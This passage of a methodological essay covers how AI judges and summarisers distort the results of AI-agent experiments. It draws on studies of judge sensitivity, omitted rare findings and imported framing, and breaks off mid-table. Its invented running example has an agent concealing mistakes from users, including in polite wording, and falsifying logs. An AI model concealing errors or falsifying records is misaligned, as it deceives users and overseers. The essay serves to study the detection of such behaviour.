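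To measure convergence across the whole dataset, Parfenova and colleagues turned each code into a list of numbers representing its meaning and estimated the codes' intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent ways they vary. The estimate fell from 7.94 to 0.64 in groups of three models and from 7.66 to 0.42 in groups of five. In groups of two, it barely changed, from 13.55 to 13.11.

These figures probably overstate the loss for a researcher who wants to compare conditions. They pool the codes from all the models in a group, and the method estimates dimension from the distances between each code and its two nearest neighbours. If the models give the same comment near-identical codes, the estimate can fall even when different comments still get different codes. When the researchers measured each model's codes separately, the estimates mostly stayed level in groups of three and fluctuated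 in groups of five. The models clearly came to agree with one another, but it is less clear that they stopped distinguishing between comments.

The study also had no control in which each model revised its codes alone. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (Fadel, Fahs and colleagues, 2026) included such a control in an experiment on debate. In one condition, 25 model agents with different assigned opinions discussed contested topics for ten rounds. In the other, the same agents revised their views without seeing anyone else's. The groups ended with less variety of opinion than the solo agents in 98 of 108 comparisons, but the solo agents also lost 44% of their variety on average. These were small models debating opinions, and coding may work differently, but the result suggests that repeated revision may cause some of the convergence that researchers attribute to discussion.

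Agreement reached through discussion is also weak evidence that the codes are right. Kim and Mitchell (2026), in *How AI Coders Discuss, Disagree, and Reach Consensus*, had two model coders apply fixed codebooks to four datasets and discuss their disagreements. Accuracy was higher when the disagreements were intense and remained unresolved. In *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), models that interacted while writing software produced fewer security flaws on average, but came to overlook the same kinds of flaw. Researchers who use discussion can at least save each model's initial independent codes to see which distinctions disappeared later.

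### A judge that misses the change

*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sets two requirements for a judge. Its verdict should stay the same when an edit leaves the construct unchanged, and it should change when an edit changes the construct. This gives two measures:

invariance = share of construct-preserving edits after which the verdict stays the same

construct sensitivity = share of construct-changing edits after which the verdict changes

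Construct sensitivity compares verdicts on two versions of the same text, unlike a coder's ordinary sensitivity. Researchers have mostly tested invariance, for example by checking whether a judge prefers longer answers or answers with bullet points.

A judge can score well on one measure and badly on the other, because the two measures concern different edits. In the extreme case, a judge that always answers "no concealment" has perfect invariance and zero construct sensitivity. It would report 0% concealment in both A and B, and rewording, reformatting or repeated testing would not expose the problem. A judge that changes its verdict after every edit has zero invariance and perfect construct sensitivity, and is just as useless. Averaging the two measures gives both judges 0.5, so Chen and colleagues recommend always reporting both measures together.

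For a judge that gives yes-or-no verdicts, construct sensitivity also limits how much of a difference can remain in the results. Editing transcripts without concealment so that the agent conceals its mistake in each one can raise the share marked as concealment by at most the share of verdicts that change, which is the judge's construct sensitivity. The actual rise equals λ, the factor by which equal error shrinks a difference. If the judge's construct sensitivity on such pairs were 0.32, the 20-point difference in the invented experiment would shrink to 6.4 points at most.

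Chen and colleagues measured both properties for one construct, whether a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence. One model edited sentences, and a model from a different family checked that the facts had stayed the same. Without knowing which sentence was the original, three people independently read all 478 pairs and decided which sentence, if either, claimed more than the evidence supported.

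Human readers made this decision because a model might miss the same things as the judges. In an earlier version, the checking model had to agree that an edit had widened the claim. It rejected all 12 edits that made a claim more forceful, each time noting the change but dismissing it as unimportant.

After the human check, 246 construct-changing edits and 96 construct-preserving ones remained. Seven judges graded the sentences, and the researchers converted the grades into verdicts using a threshold that kept each judge's invariance at 0.90 or higher. Invariance averaged 0.945 and construct sensitivity averaged 0.319, so the verdict stayed the same after about two thirds of the edits that should have changed it. Construct sensitivity ranged from 0.093 for Llama 4 Scout to 0.561 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

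### Scope and strength

The construct-changing edits made a claim either cover more situations (scope edits) or sound more forceful about the same situations (strength edits). The table shows how often the verdict changed after each type of edit, with examples based on an invented sentence: "In dry years, the method may have improved some river-flow forecasts for this basin."

| Edit | Kind | Example | Verdict changed |
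|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthen a quantifier | Scope | "some" becomes "all" | 44.5% |
| Extend to a neighbouring subject | Scope | add groundwater forecasts | 44.5% |
| Turn one observation into a general fact | Scope | "may have improved" becomes "may improve" | 35.8% |
| Widen the population | Scope | "this basin" becomes "river basins" | 29.9% |
| Remove a condition | Strength | delete "in dry years" | 37.9% |
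| Add an intensifier | Strength | add "substantially" | 23.5% |
| Remove a hedge | Strength | "may have improved" becomes "improved" | 21.0% |

Verdicts changed after about 5.5% of the edits that should have made no difference. Average construct sensitivity was 0.383 for scope and 0.262 for strength. All seven judges were more sensitive to scope than to strength, although for one the gap was only 0.003.

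The division into scope and strength is not clean, since the judges caught removed conditions, a strength edit, more often than two of the four scope edits. Chen and colleagues also report that grouping the edits by whether they change words for scope or words for certainty and degree explains the results somewhat better. The figures for individual edits are probably more useful than either grouping. For example, if condition B leads an agent to drop phrases such as "I haven't tested this" from its reports, the difference consists largely of removed hedges, which these judges missed most often.

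The judges in the study were mostly small or inexpensive models, so the figures may be too pessimistic for the strongest current ones. The sentences were all in English, and the researchers had to discard two of the five kinds of construct-preserving edit because the human readers disagreed about them. The paper mentions four domains but doesn't name them or report separate results for each. Its abstract also says that prompting for accuracy affects scope and strength in opposite ways, but the researchers did not measure this. The main result, that a judge can look very stable while missing most changes in the construct, doesn't depend on that claim. How far this holds for other constructs, such as concealment, remains untested.

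### Scores that flatten or exaggerate

A judge that gives scores can also understate a difference. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared judges' ratings of essays with reference ratings. For each one-level increase in the reference rating, the judges' ratings rose by an average of 0.14 to 0.54 levels, depending on the trait. The same comparison between two human raters gave 0.44 to 0.54 levels, so random disagreement explains much of the shortfall, but not the lowest of the judges' figures.

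An automated judge may also exaggerate a difference. In *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026), a judge and a person compared computer code before and after a model had made it more readable. They largely agreed on the ranking, but the judge's gap between the two versions was 2.8 times as large as the person's. With only 20 pairs and one human rater, the study can't establish which of them was wrong. It does show that researchers who want to know the size of a difference can't rely on agreement about rankings alone.

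Sometimes a model's internal activity contains information that its score does not. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) had two open models score news summaries. They then trained probes, which are simple statistical models, to predict expert ratings from the judges' internal activations. They measured agreement with the experts on a scale where 1 is perfect, 0 is chance and negative values mean systematic disagreement. For fluency, the scores from one of the judges, Gemma 3, had an agreement of −0.419, while the probe's predictions had 0.558.

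The probes usually did better than the scores, but they had the advantage of learning from 1,280 summaries with expert ratings. The judges also had instructions to look for formatting problems when scoring fluency, and every summary was in lower case. They may therefore have applied a different definition of fluency from the experts'. If so, clearer instructions could recover much of the lost information.

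### When coarser categories are better

If coders can't reliably tell two categories apart, separating them may add only noise. Kim and Mitchell found that model coders were more accurate with shorter codebooks. *Conversation-as-Data RAG* (2026) uses a scale of 0, 1 and 2 for its judge because of an earlier study in which GPT-4 scored answers from 1 to 10. A comparison with human scores showed that GPT-4's scores separated only three levels of quality: 1–2, 3–5 and 6–10.

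Better models may not solve this problem. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, studied four coding tasks from education, such as rating how far a teacher's reply builds on what a student said. They used the errors of two trained human coders to estimate how much of a model's error came from ambiguity in the task. GPT-5 was more accurate than GPT-3.5 on every task, but the estimated error from ambiguity differed by less than one percentage point between the two models.

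Some of that stability follows from the formula, which multiplies the model's error rate by the human error rate and divides by their sum. If people are wrong on 10% of texts and the model's error rate falls from 30% to 20%, the estimated error from ambiguity falls only from 7.5% to 6.7%. The study is evidence that some categories are hard for both people and models, but it is weaker evidence that the remaining errors are permanent.

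Two categories can be worth keeping separate even when the coder often confuses them. Suppose the coder in the invented experiment mistakes a quarter of partial disclosures for concealments and a quarter of concealments for partial disclosures. It would then report concealment in 15% of A and 25% of B, which is half the true difference. Merging the categories would erase the difference entirely. Merging makes more sense when the coder confuses the categories more often in one condition than in the other, because it removes the bias those errors cause.

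Whether it is useful to merge partial disclosure and concealment into one category depends on what the researchers want to know. If they want to know how often users get a full account of what happened, both are failures, and 40% in each condition is the right answer. If they want to know whether the prompt in condition B makes the agent more deceptive, the same figures are badly misleading.

It is therefore safer to code in as much detail as the coders can manage and merge afterwards, because splitting a merged code means going back to the transcripts. To see how much of the difference between conditions a merge hides, researchers can add up the absolute differences across all the categories and divide by two, before and after merging. This gives the share of transcripts in one condition that would have to change category to match the other. In the invented experiment, the result is (0 +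 20 + 20) ÷ 2 = 20 points with three codes and zero after merging them into two.

A merge can only lower this figure or leave it unchanged. A large fall means the merged codes moved in opposite directions. A small fall may be due to chance, especially if the codes are rare. The same check works for themes if researchers keep a count of every code by condition.

The check can't detect a distinction that none of the codes recorded. To find one, researchers have to read transcripts from different conditions that were given the same code, or plant a known difference in the data and see whether it appears in the final result.

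## What summaries leave out

Readers can at least check a codebook to see which distinctions the coder was able to record, but a summary has no such list. When a behaviour is missing from a summary, readers can't tell whether it never occurred, occurred too rarely to be included, or occurred only in transcripts that the summariser never received.

### How a rare result disappears

In the invented experiment, three of B's 1,000 transcripts contain a falsified log. Suppose the researchers save money by giving the summariser a random 50 of the 1,000. The other 950 stay unread, so the chance that the first falsified log is among them is 950 in 1,000. If it is, the chance for the second is 949 in 999, and then 948 in 998 for the third. Multiplying these gives the chance that the summariser sees none of them:

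(950 ÷ 1,000) × (949 ÷ 999) × (948 ÷ 998) ≈ 0.857

About 86% of the time, a sample of 50 transcripts contains no falsified logs, so a better model or prompt would not help the summariser find one. The researchers would have to include 631 transcripts to have a 95% chance of catching at least one. When a sample of 50 does catch one, it almost always catches exactly one, which is 2% of the sample and nearly seven times the true rate of 0.3%. Even an accurate summary of the sample therefore either misses the behaviour or makes it look more common than it is.

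Reading every transcript solves the sampling problem, but the summary still has limited space. If a 200-word summary of B gave each behaviour space in proportion to its frequency, the falsified logs would get 0.6 of a word. They will appear only if the summariser ranks findings by something other than frequency, such as severity.

Ranking by frequency can also distort common behaviours by exaggerating how much they differ between conditions. Suppose the summariser describes the two most common outcomes in each condition, which are full and partial disclosure for A, and full disclosure and concealment for B. Both descriptions are accurate, but a reader who compares them may conclude that the agent conceals its mistakes only under B, when it also does so in 10% of cases under A.

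### Summaries of summaries

A thousand long transcripts may not fit into a single prompt, so some pipelines summarise them in batches and then summarise the summaries. Suppose the researchers split B's transcripts into 20 batches of 50. The summariser now reads every transcript, but the three falsified logs will usually land in different batches, where each is one oddity among 50 transcripts. If a summariser has a 30% chance of mentioning something it finds in only one of its inputs, the chance that at least one of the three batch summaries mentions a falsified log is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. If the final summariser has the same 30% chance of keeping such a rare detail, the report mentions the falsified logs only about 20% of the time.

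Batching can also erase the main result. A batch contains an average of five concealments under A and 15 under B, and even under A, more than 99% of batches contain at least one. It would therefore be true of almost every batch in both conditions that the agent sometimes concealed its mistake. If the batch summaries included only that finding, the final summariser would receive about 20 such summaries for each condition and couldn't tell that concealment was three times as common under B.

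Batch summaries that include counts avoid this, because counts from different batches can be added up. Counting the summaries that mention a behaviour doesn't measure how often it occurs. Even if every falsified log were mentioned in its batch's summary, the behaviour would appear in 3 of 20 summaries (15%) but in 0.3% of transcripts.

### Minority opinions

Most of the evidence on how summarisers treat uncommon material comes from summaries of opinions. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) collected written answers from 300 people in the United States to each of ten questions about technology, social media and public policy. Eighteen models summarised between 10 and 300 of these answers at a time. The summaries' average scores rose with the number of answers up to about 100, then levelled off.

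To study minority views, the researchers collected 1,000 new answers to each of two questions, one on tariff policy and one on how AI changes people's lives, and had the models summarise all 1,000. They defined a minority opinion in two ways:

- The self-reported minority consisted of people who thought their opinion differed from that of most people in the country.
- The statistical minority consisted of unusual answers. Software converted each answer into numbers representing its meaning, then picked out those least like their neighbours among answers with the same stance or topic. For the tariff question, this was the most unusual 10% in each stance group.

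Of the opinions that came from people who felt in the minority or were statistical outliers, less than 10% met both definitions. One person who felt in the minority wrote only that the effect of tariffs was uncertain and that more data was needed, a view many others shared. One of the statistical outliers used AI for help with fermenting kombucha.

A small model trained on human ratings scored how well each summary represented each opinion, from 0 to 1. Minority opinions generally scored lower under both definitions.

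| Definition of minority | Gap on tariff policy | Gap on AI in people's lives |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reported | up to 0.08 | about 0.02 |
| Statistical | 0.03 on average | 0.04 on average |

Randomly chosen groups of the same relative size differed from everyone else by only 0.001 to 0.002, so group size does not explain the gaps. The gaps are modest, but the best and worst of the 18 models also differed by less than 0.1 in overall score.

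The gap for statistical outliers is partly a result of how they were chosen. The software selected opinions that were unlike the rest, so they would probably be less similar to any summary of the whole collection. The scoring model is also imprecise. Its scores have a correlation of about 0.48 with human ratings, and it may give hesitant or unusual opinions lower scores whatever the summary contains. Even if the scores are accurate, an average over roughly a tenth of the opinions gives little idea of what happens to a behaviour found in 0.3% of transcripts. Leaving out the kombucha was also surely reasonable in a summary meant for policymakers.

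### Counting before writing

If summarisers lose track of how common each view is, one remedy is to work out the frequencies before writing. In *REFER*, Huang, Fayek and Zhang (2025) prompted a model to determine how many of the texts expressed each of two views, such as positive and negative, and then to write a summary reflecting those frequencies. They tested the prompt on sets of 30 political tweets or 8 product reviews, with the views split either evenly or 75 to 25.

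The results were mixed. One of the measures compares the mix of views in the summary with the mix in the source texts, and a lower score is fairer. Adding the frequency instruction to an ordinary prompt improved GPT-4o-mini's score from 30.8 to 27.3, but worsened GPT-4o's by 1.0 and the small Llama 3.1 8B's by 5.9. The instruction worked better in combination with others. For example, adding it to a prompt that already asked for step-by-step reasoning improved the scores of GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o-mini by more than four points each.

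Li, Zhang and Chaturvedi (2025), in *Improving Fairness of Large Language Models in Multi-document Summarization*, tested a prompt that asks for a summary based on the distribution of views in the source texts. The prompt made the summaries of three small open models fairer on average but reduced their quality. A judge preferred Gemma 2's original summaries to its prompted ones by 43 to 51 percentage points for fluency, relevance and factual accuracy. For Mistral, the margins were six points or less.

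Li and colleagues had more success with training. They removed a tenth of the texts expressing an overrepresented or underrepresented view, had the model summarise what was left, and trained it to prefer the fairest summaries to the least fair. This cut systematic bias, the tendency to favour the same view across a collection of summaries, by about two thirds without a comparable loss of quality. Systematic bias matters most in an experiment because random imbalances partly cancel out over many summaries.

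In *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*, Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026) separated combining opinions from writing the summary. A model first recorded from film reviews whether each critic was positive or negative about aspects such as the plot and the pacing. An algorithm then found the set of verdicts that disagreed least with the critics overall, and a language model turned those verdicts into prose. For comparison, the same language models also summarised the reviews directly, combining the critics' opinions as they wrote.

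GPT-4.1 scored the summaries from 1 to 10. The table gives the scores for contrast (whether the summary makes disagreements explicit) and prevalence (whether it reflects how common each opinion was).

| Writing model | Contrast, combined while writing | Contrast, combined first | Prevalence, combined while writing | Prevalence, combined first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.18 | 6.42 | 1.31 | 6.62 |
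| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.25 | 6.79 | 3.52 | 6.96 |
| Qwen3 4B | 6.68 | 6.63 | 6.87 | 6.80 |
| Qwen3 14B | 6.36 | 6.71 | 6.67 | 6.93 |
| GPT-5 | 6.66 | 5.13 | 6.83 | 6.23 |

Combining the opinions before summarizing them greatly helped the two Llama models, which often produced incomplete summaries on their own. It made little difference to the Qwen models, and GPT-5 did worse with it. The algorithm may itself lose minority views. If 70 critics liked the pacing and 30 didn't, a verdict of "good" contradicts 30 critics and a verdict of "bad" contradicts 70. If the algorithm simply adds up disagreements, it will choose "good" and leave out the view of the other 30. Aghaebe and colleagues present their method as an alternative to majority voting, but on a single aspect with two possible verdicts it can give the same result.

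Researchers who have already coded their transcripts can avoid this step by giving the summariser a table of codes by condition, so that it only has to put the counts into words. The summary would then preserve the difference in concealment between A and B. It would mention the falsified logs only if they had their own code and the summariser had instructions to include rare results.

### A test of oversight through summaries

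The case for relying on summaries is stronger than these failures suggest. In July 2026, researchers published a toy experiment on whether summaries could help people oversee large amounts of research by AI agents. They generated 48 synthetic languages, each with a basic grammar that applied to most sentences and exceptions that applied to few. For each language, a strong model read 100 example translations and wrote a short summary of the grammar. A weaker model then used the summary to translate 40 new phrases, or to judge whether a given translation was correct. Every model also had a glossary, so the summary only had to convey the grammar.

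The summarisers were Claude Opus 4.8, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, and the weaker readers were Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. Gemma translated 43% of the phrases correctly with Opus's best summary, limited to 150 tokens (roughly 100 words), and 40% with all 100 examples and no summary, so the summary helped it about as much as the full data. For judging translations, the summary helped more than the examples. Qwen was too weak to translate with any summary, but Opus's summary raised its accuracy at judging translations from 51%, about chance, to 64%.

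Models that did the task well didn't necessarily summarise it well. When Sonnet translated the phrases itself, it got 93% right, compared with 99% for Opus, but its best summary helped Gemma only about as much as 15 examples did. Haiku's best summary helped Gemma less than 10 examples did.

The summarisers differed most on the rare exception rules. In one language, the prefix "donu-" marks an object that is an animal. Opus's summary was correct, but Sonnet's described the prefix as a marker of singular objects, and Haiku's as a marker of plural subjects. A summary can therefore misstate a rare pattern, which may be worse than omitting it.

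When the length limit fell below 150 tokens, all three models began to drop rules. The researchers judged each model's choices by how many examples the remaining rules covered, and Opus chose best. By that standard, a summariser should drop the rarest rule first. This makes sense if the goal is to translate as many phrases as possible, but not if it is to find falsified logs.

The researchers also corrupted some of the examples by giving them a random wrong word order. As the evidence became more contradictory, Opus often stopped committing to a word order, while Sonnet continued to state one even when half the examples were wrong. Not committing is preferable when the conflict comes from errors, but in an experiment the conflict may be the finding. If the agent behaves in opposite ways under prompts A and B, and a summariser receives the transcripts mixed together, a summary that reports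 only one behaviour misdescribes half the data, and one that reports neither leaves out the contrast.

Gemma did best with both the summary and the 100 examples, translating 50% of the phrases correctly. This combination beat the examples alone in 39 of the 48 languages. The result supports using summaries as a guide to the transcripts while keeping the transcripts available. It is unclear how far this applies to real research, because the languages had definite rules and the readers were small models. The researchers also note that the method would fail if the summariser tried to deceive its reader.

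### Lost limiting conditions

A summary can also keep a finding and drop the conditions that limit it. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific abstracts and articles. They classed a conclusion as generalised if it made a claim about a whole category of people or things without giving a quantity, stated a result in the present tense, or recommended an action. One abstract reported that two weekly doses of the diabetes drug dulaglutide had controlled young patients' blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks. Llama 3.3's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with type 2 diabetes, leaving out the doses, the placebo comparison and the 26-week period.

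Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a generalised conclusion. The table shows how many summaries of those abstracts contained one, first with a simple request for a summary and then with an added instruction not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Summariser | Simple request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
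| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

Peters and Chin-Yee single out Claude as the exception because no version's summaries differed significantly from the original texts. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the newest version they tested, generalised in 40 of its 100 summaries, twice as many as the originals, and the difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

The researchers could also compare the models with people on 100 medical articles, which experts had already summarised for the newsletter *NEJM Journal Watch*. The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles in how often they generalised. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in the experts'. The ratio of frequencies would be smaller. For example, if 30% of the experts' summaries contained a generalised conclusion,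 about 68% of the models' would. The experts were writing for other doctors, and a university press office might have generalised more often.

The study measured whether summaries were broader than their sources, not whether the broader claims were true. Some of the changes it counted are minor, such as "declines" where the paper had "declined". But such changes matter when a summary compares two conditions, because a claim with no quantity, such as "agents conceal their mistakes", can be true of both A and B. Generalising can also overstate a difference that omission would hide. A summariser that notices the three falsified logs may report that agents under B falsify their logs.

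### Why asking for accuracy made things worse

Across all the models, asking for accuracy nearly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion, although the size of the effect is uncertain (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26 times the odds). Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that the instruction may work like telling someone not to think of a pink elephant, but they did not test this. The wording may not fully explain the effect, because DeepSeek's count also rose, from 46 to 68, with a prompt that asked it to take a deep breath and work step by step.

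Chen and colleagues propose a different explanation, which distinguishes a claim's scope from its strength. They argue that asking a model to be accurate is in effect asking it to sound certain. The model might respond by covering fewer situations, which narrows the claim's scope, while dropping hedges and conditions, which makes the claim stronger. They planned to repeat the experiment, scoring scope and strength separately, but have not yet done so. They specified in advance that their explanation would fail if both moved in the same direction.

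Peters and Chin-Yee's figures fit this explanation poorly. Their measure doesn't count removed hedges, so a loss of hedges could not have produced the result. It does count switches from past to present tense, which can turn a single observation into a general fact. Chen and colleagues class that as a change of scope, so under this explanation it should have become rarer. But with the accuracy prompt, GPT-3.5 Turbo made this switch in 33 of 200 summaries, up from 23, and GPT-4 Turbo in 47, up from 41. Switches to claims about whole categories, which also broaden scope, stayed at 31 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and fell only from 51 to 47 for GPT-4 Turbo.

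The models that Peters and Chin-Yee tested are all out of date now, so the percentages they reported are no guide to current models. *Generics in science communication* (2026) included a somewhat newer model, DeepSeek-V3.1, in a comparison of how laypeople, scientists and language models interpret claims about whole categories. It raises the possibility that models overuse such claims in summaries because they treat them as more credible than scientists do. It adds that this may sometimes be appropriate, since DeepSeek often justified its ratings by referring to related findings or an established consensus. The comparison doesn't show how often the latest models write such claims.

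Researchers can check their own summariser by comparing its claims with the source, but a second model may do this poorly. The model that checked Chen and colleagues' edited sentences detected only 24% of the edits meant to broaden a claim's scope and 9% of those meant to strengthen it. People had not confirmed that all of these edits worked as intended, so the true detection rates may be somewhat higher. An easier precaution is to lower the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. In Peters and Chin-Yee's data, the odds of a generalised conclusion were 76% lower at a temperature of 0 than at 0.7.

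### When an omission is a measurement error

Every summary omits something, and an omission becomes a measurement error when it changes the answer a reader would give to the question the experiment was meant to answer. If the researchers wanted to compare A with B, a summary can safely leave out the name of the deleted file but not how often the agent concealed its mistake. Whether it can leave out the falsified logs depends on the question. They are only three of B's 300 concealments, so omitting them hardly changes the answer if the question is how often the agent conceals its mistake. But if the question is whether the prompt in B ever leads an agent to tamper with its logs, omitting them changes the answer from yes to no.

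An omission does less harm if readers know that something may have been left out. A laboratory that finds no trace of a chemical reports that the level is below what its instrument can detect, rather than that there is none. A summary can similarly state that it covers only 50 of 1,000 transcripts, or only behaviours that occurred at least ten times, so that readers don't assume a behaviour never occurred because it isn't mentioned.

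Spitale and Germani (2026), in *The 42 problem in AI-assisted research*, make a similar argument about scientific literature. They express the value of a summary as a formula:

value = share of the source a reader can reconstruct × usability ÷ effort of reading

As a summary gets shorter, the effort falls and the value at first rises. Below a critical length, though, it omits the conditions under which its claims hold, and its usability falls sharply. The formula isn't based on measurements of these quantities, so it is best read as a way of setting out the argument. Its most useful feature is that the critical length depends on the reader's question. Someone deciding whether to read a paper needs only the direction of its findings, while someone writing a clinical guideline also needs the conditions. Similarly, in the synthetic-language experiment, longer summaries eventually made Gemma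 worse at translating but never worse at judging translations.

Spitale and Germani are most worried about reuse. A summary that was good enough for one purpose can end up in a grant proposal or a guideline, where nobody remembers what it was for. They call this a prediction, because no one has yet tracked how a machine-written summary is reused. In the invented experiment, a later reader might cite a correct report of 60% full disclosure in both conditions as evidence that the prompt in B is harmless.

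The realistic alternative to a machine's summary is often no reading at all, so even an overstated summary may be better than nothing. In one study, ten physicians rated the best models' summaries of clinical texts as equivalent to medical experts' in 45% of cases and better in 36%. The argument for machine summaries has some force when a researcher wants a first impression of 1,000 transcripts, but much less when the summary becomes the published result, because readers will assume that it reflects the data.

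One proposed remedy is to link each claim to the passage that supports it, so that readers can recover what the summary omits. For an experiment, each sentence of the summary would link to particular transcripts. These links let a reader check what the summary includes, but they don't point to anything it never mentions, such as a falsified log. Links can also mislead by citing sources that don't support the claim. Spitale and Germani report that in tests of 14 models that search for and cite sources, more than 94% of the links worked, but the cited source supported the claim only 39% to 77% of the time, depending on the model.

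## When the analysing model supplies its own reading

A summary that includes everything important can still be wrong if some of its content doesn't come from the transcripts. Imported framing is analysis whose content comes from the analysing model or its prompt instead of the text. It can be hard to spot because it often looks like a sensible interpretation.

### Polite concealment

Suppose the system prompt in condition B of the invented experiment tells the agent to keep its reports warm and reassuring. As a result, 180 of the 300 concealments in B are politely worded, such as "Your folder is all tidied up, so do look through it when you get a chance!", compared with only 10 of the 100 in A. None of these messages tells the user that anything went wrong, so under the codebook they are all concealment. But the judge codes them as partial disclosure because it treats the invitation to look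 through the folder as "tactful disclosure".

| | Condition A | Condition B | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concealment, coded correctly | 10% | 30% | +20 |
| Concealment, as the judge codes it | 9% | 12% | +3 |
| Partial disclosure, coded correctly | 30% | 10% | −20 |
| Partial disclosure, as the judge codes it | 31% | 28% | −3 |

The judge makes the same mistake with every polite concealment, but B has 18 times as many as A. This causes differential error, with a sensitivity of 90% in A and 40% in B, even though the judge codes 90.5% of all transcripts correctly. A written summary could mislead readers even more if it said "Under B, the agent disclosed its mistakes more tactfully", because this makes the more deceptive condition sound more considerate.

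### Four sources and their tests

Imported framing has at least four sources, and each needs its own test.

| Source of the imported content | Test |
|---|---|
| The model's usual meaning of a term | Code the same texts under two definitions that disagree about them. The codes should change where the definitions disagree. |
| What the model already knows | Remove the text and leave only a title or name. The codes should be no better than guessing. Then reverse the key fact in the text. The codes should reverse too. |
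| A preference for its own model family | Have judges from several families assess the same texts. A family's texts should do no better with its own judge than with the others. |
| Hints in the prompt about the hypothesis or condition | Code the same texts with correct labels, swapped labels and no labels. The codes should stay the same. |

The tests also need a baseline, because a model's verdicts can change even when its input doesn't. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, had GPT-4.1, at temperature zero, compare two models' answers to 500 prompts, then repeated the run unchanged. The overall score moved by about one point, but the outcome (win, tie or loss) changed on 21.2% of the prompts. If researchers swapped the labels on their transcripts and a fifth of such verdicts changed, the labels might have had no effect.

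### The usual meaning of a term

A codebook may use a word more broadly or narrowly than a model normally does. Casanova and colleagues give the example of "you are awful at this", which might count as toxic in an online game because it insults another player, but might not count as hate speech if the definition requires an attack on a protected group.

The research behind that example is *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez, 2026), from the California Institute of Technology (Caltech). It tested nine models on five collections of online comments, each with its own definition of toxic, hateful or offensive content and human labels based on that definition. The models labelled 1,000 texts from each collection, first with only the name of the category, then with the collection's definition, examples, or both. They also labelled the texts using definitions taken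 from elsewhere.

Adding the right definition raised average accuracy only from 80.3% to 82.0%. Across prompts, extra instructions or examples corrected 34.8% of the errors the models made with the category name alone. These additions must also have made some correct labels wrong, because correcting a third of the errors would otherwise have raised accuracy by about seven points. The prompts corrected 51.8% of the errors made with a stated confidence of 60–70%, but only 20.8% of those made with a stated confidence above 90%.

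The definitions did have some effect on the models. With borrowed definitions that covered only attacks on particular groups, the models flagged too few texts, by 7 to 12 percentage points. With the two broadest definitions, they flagged too many, by 9 to 13 points. Their average confidence stayed between 85% and 91% whichever definition they received, so it could not be used to tell when a definition was wrong for the task.

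Some persistent errors have causes other than a borrowed definition. Some of the texts were single words whose meaning depended on missing context, and the human labellers may not always have followed the official definitions. One of the borrowed definitions produced slightly higher accuracy than the correct ones (82.6% against 82.0%).

There is more direct evidence that a model's own concept of a category affects how it labels texts. The researchers asked each model to explain the category in its own words and measured how closely the explanation matched the official definition. Within a collection, models whose explanations matched more closely tended to label more accurately, though the correlation was only moderate (0.41). Models that could reproduce the texts from memory were not more accurate. None of the models is newer than early 2025.

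*Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem in safety testing. When 13 LLM judges, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, were given changed definitions of what counts as unsafe, they mostly kept applying their own. But they used new information where they had no strong existing judgment. Short explanations of recent slang and events improved their scores on an English test set by about 10% on average.

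This suggests unfamiliar labels might work better than familiar words. Alloula and colleagues predicted that judges would follow a stated policy more closely if the categories were called 1 and 2 instead of "safe" and "unsafe". In the invented experiment, researchers could replace "concealment" with "category 3" and define it as any final message that doesn't mention a problem. The judge would then have less reason to consider whether a polite message feels deceptive.

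### What the model already knows

A model may also answer from memory. Windisch, Koechli and colleagues tested this in *Evidence Use and Identifier-Conditioned Prior Knowledge in Large Language Model Classification*. They asked GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.5 whether each of 250 published cancer trials had met its main goal. They removed information step by step, then edited the abstracts to report the opposite result.

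| What the models received | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Title and abstract | 96–97% |
| Title only | 79–88% |
| DOI (the article's identification code) only | 63–67% |
| Title and abstract with the result reversed | 96–99% |
| Reversed title and abstract, plus the original DOI | 95–99% |

For the reversed abstracts, an answer counted as correct if it matched the edited text. Always answering that the trial had succeeded would have been right 58.4% of the time with the original results. The models did only slightly better than that when given just the DOI, and for two of the three the difference could easily be due to chance.

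The accuracy with titles alone is more striking because few titles stated the outcome outright (only 13 of the 250 needed editing when the researchers reversed the results). The models probably relied on memory, or on clues such as the type of treatment.

These models evidently had relevant background knowledge, but their answers almost always followed the abstract when it stated a different result. The danger is greater when a text is vague or incomplete. If a transcript in the invented experiment breaks off before the agent's final report, a coder might fill the gap with what such agents usually do. This would distort the comparison between conditions if transcripts broke off more often in one than in the other.

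### Preference for the same model family

It is hard to tell whether a judge is biased towards its own model family, because that family's answers may be better. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) addressed this with a crossed design, in which every judge assesses every family's answers. One judge from each of four open model families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5) compared the answers two at a time, in both orders. With 194 prompts, 6 pairs of families, 2 orders and 4 judges, this produced 9,312 judgments.

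In the table, support is the share of comparisons that a family's answers won, with ties counting as half.

| Family that wrote the answers | Support from its own judge | Average support from the other judges | Same-family lift (points) | Common statistic (points) |
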